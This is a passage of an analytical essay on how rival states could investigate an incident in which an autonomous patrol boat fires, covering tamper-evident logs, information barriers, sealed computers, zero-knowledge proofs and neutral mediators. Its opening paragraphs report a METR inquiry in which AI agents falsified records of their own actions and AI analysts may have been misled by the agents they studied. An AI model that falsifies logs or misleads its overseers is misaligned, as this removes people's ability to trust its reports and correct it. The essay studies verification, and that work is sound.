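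The investigators could say this much about motives because the agents had written out their reasoning. The patrol boat's classifier produces a label and a confidence figure without reasons. METR could not run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A and B should agree in advance to keep a working copy, since investigators cannot do a replay without one.

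The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified records of their own actions. All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better forgeries. Most transcripts also had short gaps, and none gave exact times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

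This problem is less serious for a simple classifier, which cannot edit a log. An intruder on the boat's computer might be able to, and so might a more capable AI agent that ran the whole vessel. The log should therefore be on a separate device that receives data from the boat's computer but takes no commands from it. The device would still store any false reading it received, so the team would also need B's radar and the count of missing rounds.

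There was also far too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. METR reports that these analysts made mistakes it didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. Using AI to read a navy's logs might save days, but B would be right to object if A had supplied the model.

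OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators, none of which covered how well its safeguards had worked. It could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the online forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

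By METR's account, OpenAI was fairly cooperative, and no government was threatening to attack it. A navy protecting a weapon would probably give investigators less access, so the 36-hour schedule seems optimistic for anything beyond basic facts. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

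### Grading the claims

The neutral team could split its work in the same way, with a short report before B's deadline and a longer one later. Both reports would be easier for B's cabinet to use if the team graded each claim separately instead of giving one verdict on whether the shooting was an accident. The grades below assume that A cooperates, that A deposited hashes before the voyage, and that the boat survived.

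| Claim | Best evidence | What an inquiry could do |
|---|---|---|
| The boat fired at 04:11 and the cutter had not | Radar, video, count of rounds | Confirm |
| The weights file aboard is the one A deposited | Matching hash | Confirm |
| Nobody changed the log after the shooting | Hashes sent to the neutral party at the time | Confirm, for entries the hashes cover |
| The boat was running the deposited software when it fired | Attestation minutes earlier, inspection of the wiring | Make likely |
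| The classifier mistook the cutter for a threat | Log, replay, B's radar and video | Make likely |
| A command from a known console preceded the shots | Matching records on the console and the boat | Confirm the command; make likely who gave it |
| Nobody in A ordered the shots by any route | Radio recordings, logs, interviews | Make likely at best |
| An outsider tampered with the software | Mismatched hash, foreign code | Make likely; seldom settle who did it |
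| A's officers knew of the fault beforehand | Test reports, messages | Confirm if a document turns up; otherwise not settle |
| A's officers sent the boat out hoping it would fire | Interviews, the timing of changes to settings | Not settle, unless someone confesses or left a record |

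## Proving facts without giving up military secrets

Investigators can establish little about the software unless A hands over the boat's log, sensor recordings and classifier weights. Even an innocent government has good reason to refuse, because the evidence that would clear it would also show B how to deceive or defeat the boat. For nuclear warheads, engineers have built equipment that lets an inspector check a warhead without seeing the secret measurement. Computer scientists are trying to do the same for software.

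### What B could learn from the evidence

The log records how far away each vessel was when the boat first detected it. If the boat never detected a fishing vessel beyond six kilometres in rain, B learns how close its own ships can come undetected in those conditions. The sensor recordings contain the radar's frequencies, which B's jammers could then target. The classifier's weights are the most dangerous to give away, because B could run the classifier on its own computers, try a million disguises for a missile boat and keep one that the classifier labels a ferry. That disguise would work against every boat in A's fleet that carried the same classifier.

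Even a short finding can reveal too much. Suppose the inquiry clears A by reporting that the classifier mistakes coastguard cutters for hostile craft at dusk. Until A retrains the classifier, anyone who reads the report would know how to make A's boats fire on the wrong target. A would want the report to confirm the fault without describing it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this dilemma to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can expose weaknesses the state could exploit in a war. Daley's own example is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Moscow offered three. Each inspection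 would have given Washington some assurance, but also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

A neutral inspector reduces the risk because B receives only a conclusion, but the inspector still handles the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that an inspector's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped. B might bribe an inspector or hack a laptop, and a larger team gives B more chances. If each inspector independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret (an invented figure), the chance that at least one member of a team of five leaks it is almost 10%, or 1 − 0.98⁵. The paper suggests barring inspectors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. It also considers making them live in isolation for years, but says this would be unworkable in most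 cases.

### Letting inspectors see part of the boat

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" on another's territory, and that state must admit the inspectors unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop them. The inspected state can negotiate what they see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether the substances listed in the convention are present. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

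This procedure, known as managed access, would suit the patrol boat's hardware. A could cover the radar and let the inspectors examine the gun, the magazine and the cable that carries commands to the gun. Random selection is less reassuring on a boat. If A has hidden a second computer in one of 20 closed compartments and the inspectors may open five, they have a 25% chance of finding it. To have a 90% chance, they would have to open 18, which would expose most of A's secrets.

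The convention's timetable is also too slow for B. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site, more than twice as long as B's cabinet has. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so there is no record of how the rules would work between two angry governments.

Microsoft and Huawei already give governments a form of managed access to software, letting them examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. A's inspectors could read the boat's rules for opening fire in the same way, since those may be only a few thousand lines long. But a person who reads ten million weights learns almost nothing from them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing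 about its calculations without special tools.

### A green light or a red light

Nuclear inspectors needed special tools for a similar reason. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify nuclear material released from the two countries' weapons programmes (IAEA, 2001). The agency had to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon, but detailed measurements could reveal the weapon's design, which neither country could legally share.

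The three parties' solution was an information barrier, equipment that takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists the properties the equipment would check: whether plutonium was present, its mix of isotopes and its mass. Detectors would measure gamma rays and neutrons, and a computer behind the barrier would compare the results with agreed reference values and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

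Each side had to trust a machine that the other might have rigged. A Russian-built device could show a pass for every container, and an American-built one could secretly store the measurements. All three parties therefore took part in the initial design of the system, AVNG. According to Smith's paper *AVNG*, the United States paid for the system, and the Russian laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated it in Russia. The inspectors also had to be able to check and calibrate the equipment with unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike the objects they would later measure.

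American engineers showed a separate prototype to Russian visitors, who chose a sample of plutonium oxide for the machine to measure again. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the system also shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. Before the technology could be used, elections brought new administrations to both countries, and they decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea, a nuclear consultant, puts it. VNIIEF's prototype was not ready for a demonstration until 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

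Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) tested a simpler barrier in a full exercise on how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state was dismantling its own. They swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a nuclear power with ten bombs left, and Britain playing the inspectors from "Luvania", which had none. In June 2009 the British team spent a week following one mock bomb through a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so neither team could learn anything useful for making a weapon.

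Engineers from the two countries had designed the barrier together and built one copy each. A detector measured gamma rays, and the device showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light if it didn't. It then deleted the measurement. The inspectors could ask the hosts to swap parts of the device and could take the replaced parts apart to look for changes. They used the barrier four times, and it confirmed the material each time.

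The hosts protected everything else with managed access. They made the inspectors hand over phones and watches, supplied numbered notepads and read every note before it left the building. The inspectors mixed glitter into the glue on the hosts' seals. The random pattern was almost impossible to copy, so comparing photographs of it would reveal a swapped seal. At the end the hosts were satisfied that they had given nothing away, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout.

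Some problems were mundane. Seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts had also covered some tools, and a covered tool could have hidden stolen material. Norway and the United Kingdom add that a host must consider what someone could learn by combining separate answers.

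The inspectors could follow the container, but they couldn't prove that it had held a real bomb of the declared type to begin with. This was the most serious problem, and the exercise had not tried to solve it. A green light for plutonium would show that an object contained the right material, but a fake could contain it too. The hashes in the patrol-boat case have the same weakness. They let inspectors follow a weights file from the day A deposited it, but can't show that A deposited the classifier it really uses.

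The British team also called the hosts' cooperation exemplary, and B could hardly expect the same from A. Another exercise, by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011, showed that confidence in such a process could be easily disrupted, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### A sealed computer in a neutral country

The closest equivalent for software is a computer that both sides have inspected, in a place neither controls. It runs an agreed test on secret data and releases only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre of this kind, preferably in a state that favours neither side. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent, and either side could destroy the stored data if it feared theft.

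For the patrol boat, engineers from A and B would first examine the computer and the test program together, ideally in peacetime. After the shooting, A would load the weights, the software and the sensor recording in encrypted form. The computer would calculate their hashes and compare them with those the neutral party already held. B would load its radar track, which it also wants to keep secret because the track shows how well its coastal radar works. The computer would check that the recording matched the track, replay the encounter 1,000 times with small variations, and show one of three lights. Green would mean that the software opened fire in at least half of the runs, red would mean that it opened fire in fewer than half, and amber would mean that the data didn't match or the test didn't finish. The computer would then erase everything.

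A single machine in a locked room would be enough to run the replays, and two navies could inspect it far more thoroughly than a data centre. Suppose each replay contains 600 images and the classifier needs 10¹⁰ operations per image. All 1,000 replays would then take 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 15 seconds.

A would have to trust that the machine kept no copy, B would have to trust that it ran the agreed program, and both would have to trust the host country not to seize the machine. A could cheat by loading a false recording, unless the boat had sent out a hash of the real one before A had time to change it. If A expected a red light, it could destroy the data, so the agreement should treat doing so as a refusal to cooperate.

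B could cheat by asking too many questions. Suppose B is allowed to ask whether the boat would fire on a cutter at a given distance. If the boat's limit lies between 0 and 4,000 metres, each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers locate the limit to within about four metres. The two navies should therefore fix the list of questions in peacetime and allow no others without A's consent.

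B also has a reason to keep some of the comparison images secret. If A knew them all in advance, it could prepare a version of the classifier that behaved well only on those images. But A can't tell whether hidden images are meant to test the classifier fairly or to find its weaknesses. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests using open tests, which both sides can read, to check what the hidden ones measure, though nobody has shown that this works between rivals.

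Parts of such a system have worked between cooperating organisations. In a Lawfare article, Ben Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing one another the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a version for data centres, in which the inspecting side holds signed hashes and can later demand that a random part of the evidence go into a secure test environment.

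Rival states would try much harder to break in. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that small computing clusters that both sides can secure still need to be built. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that construction could start immediately, but that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. It estimates that a crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year.

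### Secure chips

Secure hardware might make the neutral room unnecessary. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the computer's owner can't read. The chip also produces a signed record of which program is running there. A could keep the machine at its own naval base, load the boat's model weights and send B the signed result. If B trusted the chip, it would know that the agreed program had produced that result.

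This is the only method for secret computation that companies can already buy. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support it, and Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial AI models. But he warns that its designers didn't expect a great power to attack it, and that it might be foolhardy to assume the United States or China would fail if either tried. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had similar doubts about existing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes the available features as a patchwork that engineers could extend to a whole data centre, with cameras and access controls that outsiders can check.

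B is most at risk when A has the machine, because A's engineers could open it, extract the secret key and sign a false result. B also has to trust the manufacturer, which is a problem if the chip comes from A or one of A's allies. Nobody can examine the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore favours simpler chips from older production lines, which both sides could check or even make together. These chips would be slower, but the patrol boat's classifier is small enough to run on one.

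Another option in the report is to put secure hardware on the weapon itself. Both sides would watch A load the classifier onto the boat, and a chip on board would encrypt the weights with a key that exists only in that chip. Inspectors could later check a fingerprint of the encrypted file, perhaps even in wreckage, without being able to read the weights. If B's cutter had sunk the boat, B could let inspectors examine the wreck without exposing A's classifier. No such hardware is known to exist, and the report's guess is that developing it would take several years of focused work. A would also have to reload the software under supervision after every update.

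### Proof that reveals nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without saying which is which. Your friend shows you the balls, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. If the colours differ, you can always tell him whether he swapped them. If they are the same, you have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, your friend is almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

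A could prove a statement about the classifier in a broadly similar way. Its computer would break the calculation into a very long list of small arithmetic steps and fix every number in advance using codes that hide them. B's computer would then issue random challenges, which a false result would almost certainly fail. A could prove that "the weights with this hash, given the recording with that hash, label the contact hostile with at least 90% confidence" without B learning anything else about the weights or the recording.

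B would need to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not A, a host country or a chipmaker. But *Verification for International AI Governance* called the computing burden enormous in 2025 and judged the method impractical at scale. It also doubted that such proofs could answer every question about AI. A small classifier is an easier case than a large language model. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. On the same chip as before, A could prove the result of one replay of 600 images in about 25 minutes. Proving all 1,000 replays would take 17 days, much too long for B's cabinet to wait.

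A proof also can't show that its inputs were genuine, and neither can a sealed computer or a secure chip. All three depend on records that A locked against changes before it had a reason to lie.

### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Harack, the lead author of *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks that software can largely avoid the old problem of inspectors learning secrets while they check facts. Human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can read a program line by line and confirm that it stores and sends only the answer they agreed to share. The Oxford group, which describes itself as "cautious optimists", believes that states can already verify some facts about less sensitive computing, but that protecting state secrets will take serious investment.

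Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that improving one part of a verification system can make another part worse. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Domestic critics on that side then use the doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis software doesn't end the cycle, because software that is good at detecting violations is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. A state must also consider what a rival could learn from the same data with the tools available in ten years.

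The boat's hashes illustrate the dispute. If every boat at sea sends the neutral party a hash every ten minutes, anyone who sees the messages can count the boats at sea. A could instead send one combined hash for the whole fleet each day, an option that *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses. That would hide the number, but it would give A up to a day, instead of ten minutes, to alter a log. Boats in port could also send hashes so that the count never changed, which is the kind of engineering solution the optimists have in mind. But if boats at sea lost contact more often than boats in port, the gaps would still hint at how many were at sea, which supports Daley's view that some leakage is unavoidable.

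Daley's argument is about an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. Inspectors would collect data for years, and a rival could combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and power records. Investigators of a single shooting would ask a few questions once. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 256 possibilities (2⁸), while the classifier consists of millions of numbers. The risk of gradual leakage is therefore much smaller after a single incident, provided B can't keep adding questions. The risk grows again if A's boats must send records throughout peacetime.

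His point about domestic critics applies fully to B. After a green light, a minister who wants to strike can say that A might have faked the recording, bribed the host or hidden a second computer. All of these are possible, and disproving them would require the access that A refused at the start. Engineers can estimate how difficult each trick would be, but B's cabinet has to decide how much doubt it will accept. Daley suggests that experts test such objections in advance and publish how much uncertainty remains. If B's navy had helped run those tests, B's ministers would find it harder to present a known objection as new.

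The two positions are closest on weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* itself treats weapons as a difficult exception, because a rival could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to defeat it. For the patrol boat, the realistic aim is to get a few answers from A without exposing the design.

### Questions with a yes or no answer

All these tools work best when both sides can define the question before they know the answer, and when a machine can settle it from existing records.

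| Question | Would a sealed yes-or-no test work? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the weights file the one A deposited? | Yes | A may have used another file at sea |
| Was the threat threshold at its approved setting? | Yes, if the log records it | A false entry would pass |
| Do A's log and B's radar agree on the ships both could see? | Yes, with an agreed margin of error | It can't check what only A could see |
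| Did the software open fire in at least half of the replays? | Yes | The recording must be genuine |
| Did a recorded command to fire precede the shots? | Yes | An unrecorded command leaves no trace |
| Did A's officers know of the fault? | In part | A machine can search reports but can't tell what officers understood |
| Did A take reasonable precautions? | No | It is a legal judgment |
| Did somebody in A want the boat to fire? | No | Motive may be in no record |

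A sealed test would be most useful for comparing A's log with B's radar, because both navies have secrets to protect. The computer could report only whether at least 45 of the 50 vessels on B's track also appear in A's log. Neither side would see which ships the other had missed.

Precautions are the hardest to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that turning legal requirements into rules a computer can apply will be extremely difficult. Programmers could check whether A ran at least 10,000 tests, but lawyers would still disagree about whether those tests were realistic enough.

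The harder questions matter a great deal to B's decision. In the earlier invented example, a replay alone was not enough to make B's cabinet hold its fire, and inspectors also had to look for an earlier report of the fault and find none. A sealed computer could run the replay, but somebody would probably have to read A's test reports, since a keyword search would miss a fault that an engineer had described in other words. Those reports list every weakness A has found in its boat, so A may be less willing to show them than any other document. One person could read them in a locked room at A's base and report only whether they mention the fault, if both governments were willing to trust that person.

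## Who both sides would accept as neutral

B will have to decide whether to believe the third party that reads A's test reports. Game theorists who study mediation have found that a third party's impartiality can help or hurt, depending on what it has to do and where it gets its information.

### Why a friend can be easier to believe

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it wouldn't. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, Russian officials told Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

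*Which Side Are You On* (Kydd, 2003) attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain, so he had a reason to give his warning even if it was false. Russia favoured Serbia and did not want to talk it into an unnecessary concession. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts that Russia was still loyal to Milosevic by then and that the invasion threat was important.

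In Kydd's model, a state doesn't know whether its opponent will fight or is bluffing. A mediator has some information of its own about this and can advise the state to concede or hold firm. Concessions make war less likely, so a mediator that cares only about peace will always advise conceding, and the state learns nothing from the advice. A mediator that also wants the state to give up as little as possible would tell it when the opponent was bluffing, so the state can believe that mediator when it advises a concession.

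Kydd's model is about willingness to fight, but B has a similar problem with an inquiry. The invented team described earlier clears A in 32 of 40 real malfunctions and 6 of 60 deliberate attacks. If B trusts the team to be honest, a clearance raises its estimate of the chance of a malfunction to about 84%. If B suspects that the team, to prevent a war, would also clear A in one in ten of the cases it would otherwise not clear, the estimate after a clearance is only about 74%. That is just under the 75% at which B's cabinet would hold its fire, so the clearance would not stop B from firing even if the team were honest.

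B would more readily believe its own ally, but A would be very unlikely to let that ally aboard the boat. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare partly because a state close enough to one side to have its trust often knows little about the other.

Other research is more favorable to neutral parties. Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* finds, in both a model and historical data, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. *Biased Mediation* finds that the parties will accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and that a biased mediator they accept can be as effective as a neutral one.

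Kydd (2006) later studied mediators who try to build trust between two sides. In a single encounter, a mediator biased towards one side fails, and so does one who wants only cooperation. However, a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome limited bias or indifference. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democracies have more to lose by lying, because their press is more likely to expose it. Switzerland has both reasons to be honest, since it expects to offer its services again and is a democracy. The press is a weaker check on a confidential inquiry, because journalists can't compare the report with evidence they never see.

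### What a messenger can add

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) asked where the mediator gets its information. In their example, two countries dispute something worth 1, such as a piece of territory. War would inflict losses of 0.1 on Country 1 and either 0.1 or 0.5 on Country 2, with equal probability. Only Country 2 knows which of the two its losses would be.

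Suppose Country 1 has a 40% chance of winning a war against Country 2. If it demands half the territory, Country 2 will accept whether its costs of war are high or low. If it demands 90%, Country 2 will accept only if its costs are high, and will otherwise fight. Country 1 takes the 50% risk of war because the larger demand gives it an average payoff of 60% of the territory's value, compared with 50% for the smaller demand.

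An honest message from Country 2 could prevent that war, but Country 2 has no reason to send one if its costs are high. It keeps 0.1 of the territory if it admits its costs and 0.5 if it pretends they are low. It would tell a mediator the same lie if it expected the mediator to pass the message on.

Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who knows only what the two countries tell it can bring about only outcomes they could also reach by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator wants and however often it travels between them. The proof assumes that the mediator can't check the countries' claims, offer rewards or make threats. It also assumes that each country is free to reject a settlement and is unsure only about the other's private cost of fighting. They note that a related model, in which the countries are unsure who would win, gives different results.

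Fey and Ramsay also examined data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Go-betweens without earlier fact-finding had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while arbitration and conciliation did. The estimate for go-betweens was positive but imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a useful effect. A study by Burcu Savun, which Fey and Ramsay summarise, gives stronger evidence that independent information helps mediators. It predicted that mediators with a lot of independent information would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 1.4% for those with none.

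A can tell a Swiss ambassador that its boat malfunctioned as easily as it can tell B, so hearing it from the ambassador gives B no better evidence. A messenger is still useful when the two sides can't talk directly. Fey and Ramsay give the examples of the United States and Iran, which have no embassies in each other's countries, and of the secret talks before the Oslo accords, in which Norway gave Israel and the Palestinians political cover. The Swiss channel of 2020 was useful in this way because it carried messages between the United States and Iran.

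An inquiry can add much more, because inspectors can count the boat's remaining rounds and test its classifier themselves. If they read only what A selects, they are just relaying A's account, as a messenger would. They also can't measure what A's officers wanted. Fey and Ramsay say a mediator can learn that kind of private fact only from the people concerned.

Evidence that B can check also makes it less of a problem if the chair is willing to lie to keep the peace. For example, B's engineers could inspect the sealed computer and see its green light for themselves. An inquiry therefore needs access and skill more than perfect impartiality. A messenger most needs both governments to be willing to talk to it.

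### Switzerland, the Gulf and Pakistan during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Switzerland offered its good offices the same day. Earlier that month, Oman had mediated two rounds of talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva, but they failed. In Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026), Daniel Moeckli of ETH Zurich said that outsiders couldn't tell how much the United States and Iran were using the Swiss channel. He added that it was one of many and might have lost some of its earlier momentum.

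Switzerland's neutrality has been in dispute since the country joined the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no longer neutral. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told Swissinfo that the sanctions may also have made Tehran fear that Switzerland would freeze Iranian funds. The Swiss politician Gerhard Pfister complained that Swiss mediation had helped stabilise a "murderous" Iranian regime.

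Geneva is nevertheless still used as a venue. On 17 February 2026 it hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme and on ending the war in Ukraine, according to AFP's *Iran, Ukraine talks spark diplomatic merry-go-round in Geneva* (2026). A government that objects to Switzerland as a representative may still agree to meet there.

A neutral country can also quickly become a target. Iran's retaliation in the war hit Qatar, Oman and Saudi Arabia, and Qatar said it would not mediate while Iran was attacking it. Although Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, it had earlier brokered a deal between Washington and Tehran to release $6 billion of Iranian funds in exchange for American detainees. A and B would therefore need at least one reserve third party from another region.

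In *The State of Global Peace and Conflict*, a speech to a UN mediation course, GCSP director Thomas Greminger (2026) says Pakistan and Oman were among the states that stepped forward to mediate over Iran. He welcomes such efforts but complains that too many current talks are badly prepared and depend on shuttle diplomacy by people with little expertise. Pakistan borders Iran, has ties with both Washington and Beijing, and had good reason to want the fighting to stop. Those ties make it a useful host or messenger, but they don't qualify it to judge why a military AI system fired.

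Acceptance also depends on who is fighting. India would be unlikely to let Pakistani inspectors aboard one of its ships, because the two countries fought a four-day conflict in May 2025. A long record as an intermediary does not guarantee a role either. Switzerland had represented Iran and Saudi Arabia in each other's capitals for most of their seven-year break in relations, but China brokered their reconciliation in 2023 without Switzerland.

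### Comparing the candidates

The table gives rough judgements of how each candidate would do in a case like the patrol-boat shooting.

| Candidate | Acceptance | Technical skill | Security of evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Wide, but Russia objects since the sanctions | Strong universities; little public record of examining weapons software | Good sites, foreign chips | Hours for a message, longer for a team |
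| Norway | Good, except where NATO is a rival | Has rehearsed warhead inspections | Good, but a rival may fear leaks to NATO | Similar to Switzerland |
| Singapore | Good with both the US and China, though it depends on both | Skilled engineers, no known record of arms inspections | Good sites, foreign chips | Fast for incidents in Asia |
| Gulf states | Varies by country and conflict | Can pay outside experts | Foreign technology, and sites may come under attack | Fast for messages, if not at war |
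| Pakistan | Useful with Iran, unlikely with India | Has weapons engineers, but no known record of such inquiries | Military ties with China may worry the US | Fast for messages |
| UN Secretary-General | Broad in principle, but great powers may ignore the offer | Would have to borrow experts | Staff from many countries, so leaks are hard to rule out | Fast to offer help, slow to form a team |
| Specialised body | The US and China seem unlikely to join | Potentially the best | Own laboratory, but an attractive target for spies | Fast once it exists, years to create |

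Norway's NATO membership would trouble Russia or China. But if B were a NATO country, it might, by Kydd's argument, trust a Norwegian's advice to show restraint more than a stranger's. Singapore would be more readily accepted as neutral in Asia. It hosted the meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018, and it lets American warships use its naval base while trading heavily with China.

Greminger says that great-power rivalry has largely pushed the UN Secretary-General aside and that the UN is not involved in settling the most serious conflicts, including those in Iran and Ukraine. He hopes the next Secretary-General will revive the role of good offices. He also thinks the UN can help with technical matters when someone else leads, as it did with the deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea. For the patrol boat, the UN could supply a chairperson and a secure room while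 engineers from elsewhere examined the classifier.

A specialised body modelled on the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would have permanent inspectors and procedures that its members had already accepted. It could copy the OPCW's practice of sending samples to at least two laboratories, so that no single country's scientists decide the result. But it would hold many states' secrets in one place, which would make it a target for espionage. In 2018 Dutch officials caught Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked next to its headquarters.

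The great powers have shown little interest in common institutions of this kind. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* reports that the United States and China refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) predicts that the same reluctance will complicate any attempt to combine the separate talks on military AI in one UN forum. Smaller states could start an agency without them, but it would have no right to inspect American or Chinese boats.

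A network of contacts would be cheaper. Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a regional "AI crisis liaison network" built on existing networks of computer emergency teams. The proposal is meant for civilian problems such as deepfakes and market crashes. A military version could help B find a qualified engineer at any hour, but someone else would still have to get the engineer aboard the boat.

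### Borrowed chips and scarce experts

Almost every candidate would have to use technology from the United States or China, the two countries most likely to need a neutral inquiry. If inspectors loaded B's radar track onto an American cloud service, American courts could order the company to hand over the data, even if the server was in Zurich. A Chinese service would give the other side similar worries. Swiss public research institutions released their own language model, Apertus, in 2025, but they trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia.

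Equipment from a neutral country would not necessarily be trustworthy either. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, including Iran's, while the CIA secretly owned it and could read many of their messages. A government that remembers this will want to inspect the equipment, wherever its maker is based.

The patrol boat's classifier is small enough to replay without a cloud service, which avoids most of this problem. Inspectors could run the replays on two offline computers, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips. If the software opened fire in 870 of 1,000 replays on one and 868 on the other, differences in how the chips round numbers could explain the gap. If the figures were 870 and 200, the inspectors would know that something was wrong with at least one machine. Either computer might secretly store the data, so officials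 from A and B should watch the team destroy the storage from both afterwards.

Long logs are harder because a small team may need AI to read them, as METR did at OpenAI. A neutral team could give the same logs to an American and a Chinese model, both running offline, and have people check every point where the models disagreed. This would catch a bias that only one model had, but not a mistake that both made.

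People are harder to replace than chips because few engineers understand both machine learning and weapons, and many of those who do are employed by armed forces, arms makers or AI companies. If each expert on a list had a one-in-four chance of being free, willing and acceptable to both sides, the list would need 23 names to give a 95% chance of finding three at short notice. Someone would also have to test the list with regular practice calls to keep it from going out of date, as the UN's register of fact-finding experts did.

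### One expert from each side and a neutral chair

A and B could each send one of their own engineers, with a chair from a third country, instead of looking for three neutral engineers. The theory of bias gives a good argument for this. If the advice was to hold fire, B's cabinet would find it easiest to believe B's own expert, who has no reason to excuse A and sees the tests directly rather than relying on A's account.

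Suppose, with invented figures, that B's expert would sign a statement clearing A in 70% of real malfunctions and 5% of deliberate attacks. If B again starts from a 40% estimate of a malfunction, then in 100 such incidents the expert would clear A in 28 of the 40 malfunctions and 3 of the 60 attacks. The expert's signature would therefore raise B's estimate of a malfunction to about 90% (28 in 31). If pressure from B's navy made the expert sign half as often in both kinds of case, a signature would be just as convincing, but B would hold its fire in only 14 of the 40 malfunctions instead of 28.

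The chair should therefore not settle every disagreement by a casting vote. If A's expert always said "malfunction" and B's always said "attack", the chair alone would decide the verdict, and B would again wonder whether the chair just wanted peace. The team could instead list its findings and record who accepts each one. A's expert might accept that someone lowered the threat threshold the evening before, while B's might accept that no radio order reached the boat. Such findings would be more believable because each expert would be conceding something awkward for their own government.

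A would object that B's expert was learning about its weapon. A could limit the expert to the sealed computer's answers, the gun and the count of rounds, and let only the chair read the test reports. B would then depend on the chair for the test reports, the only evidence its own expert couldn't see.

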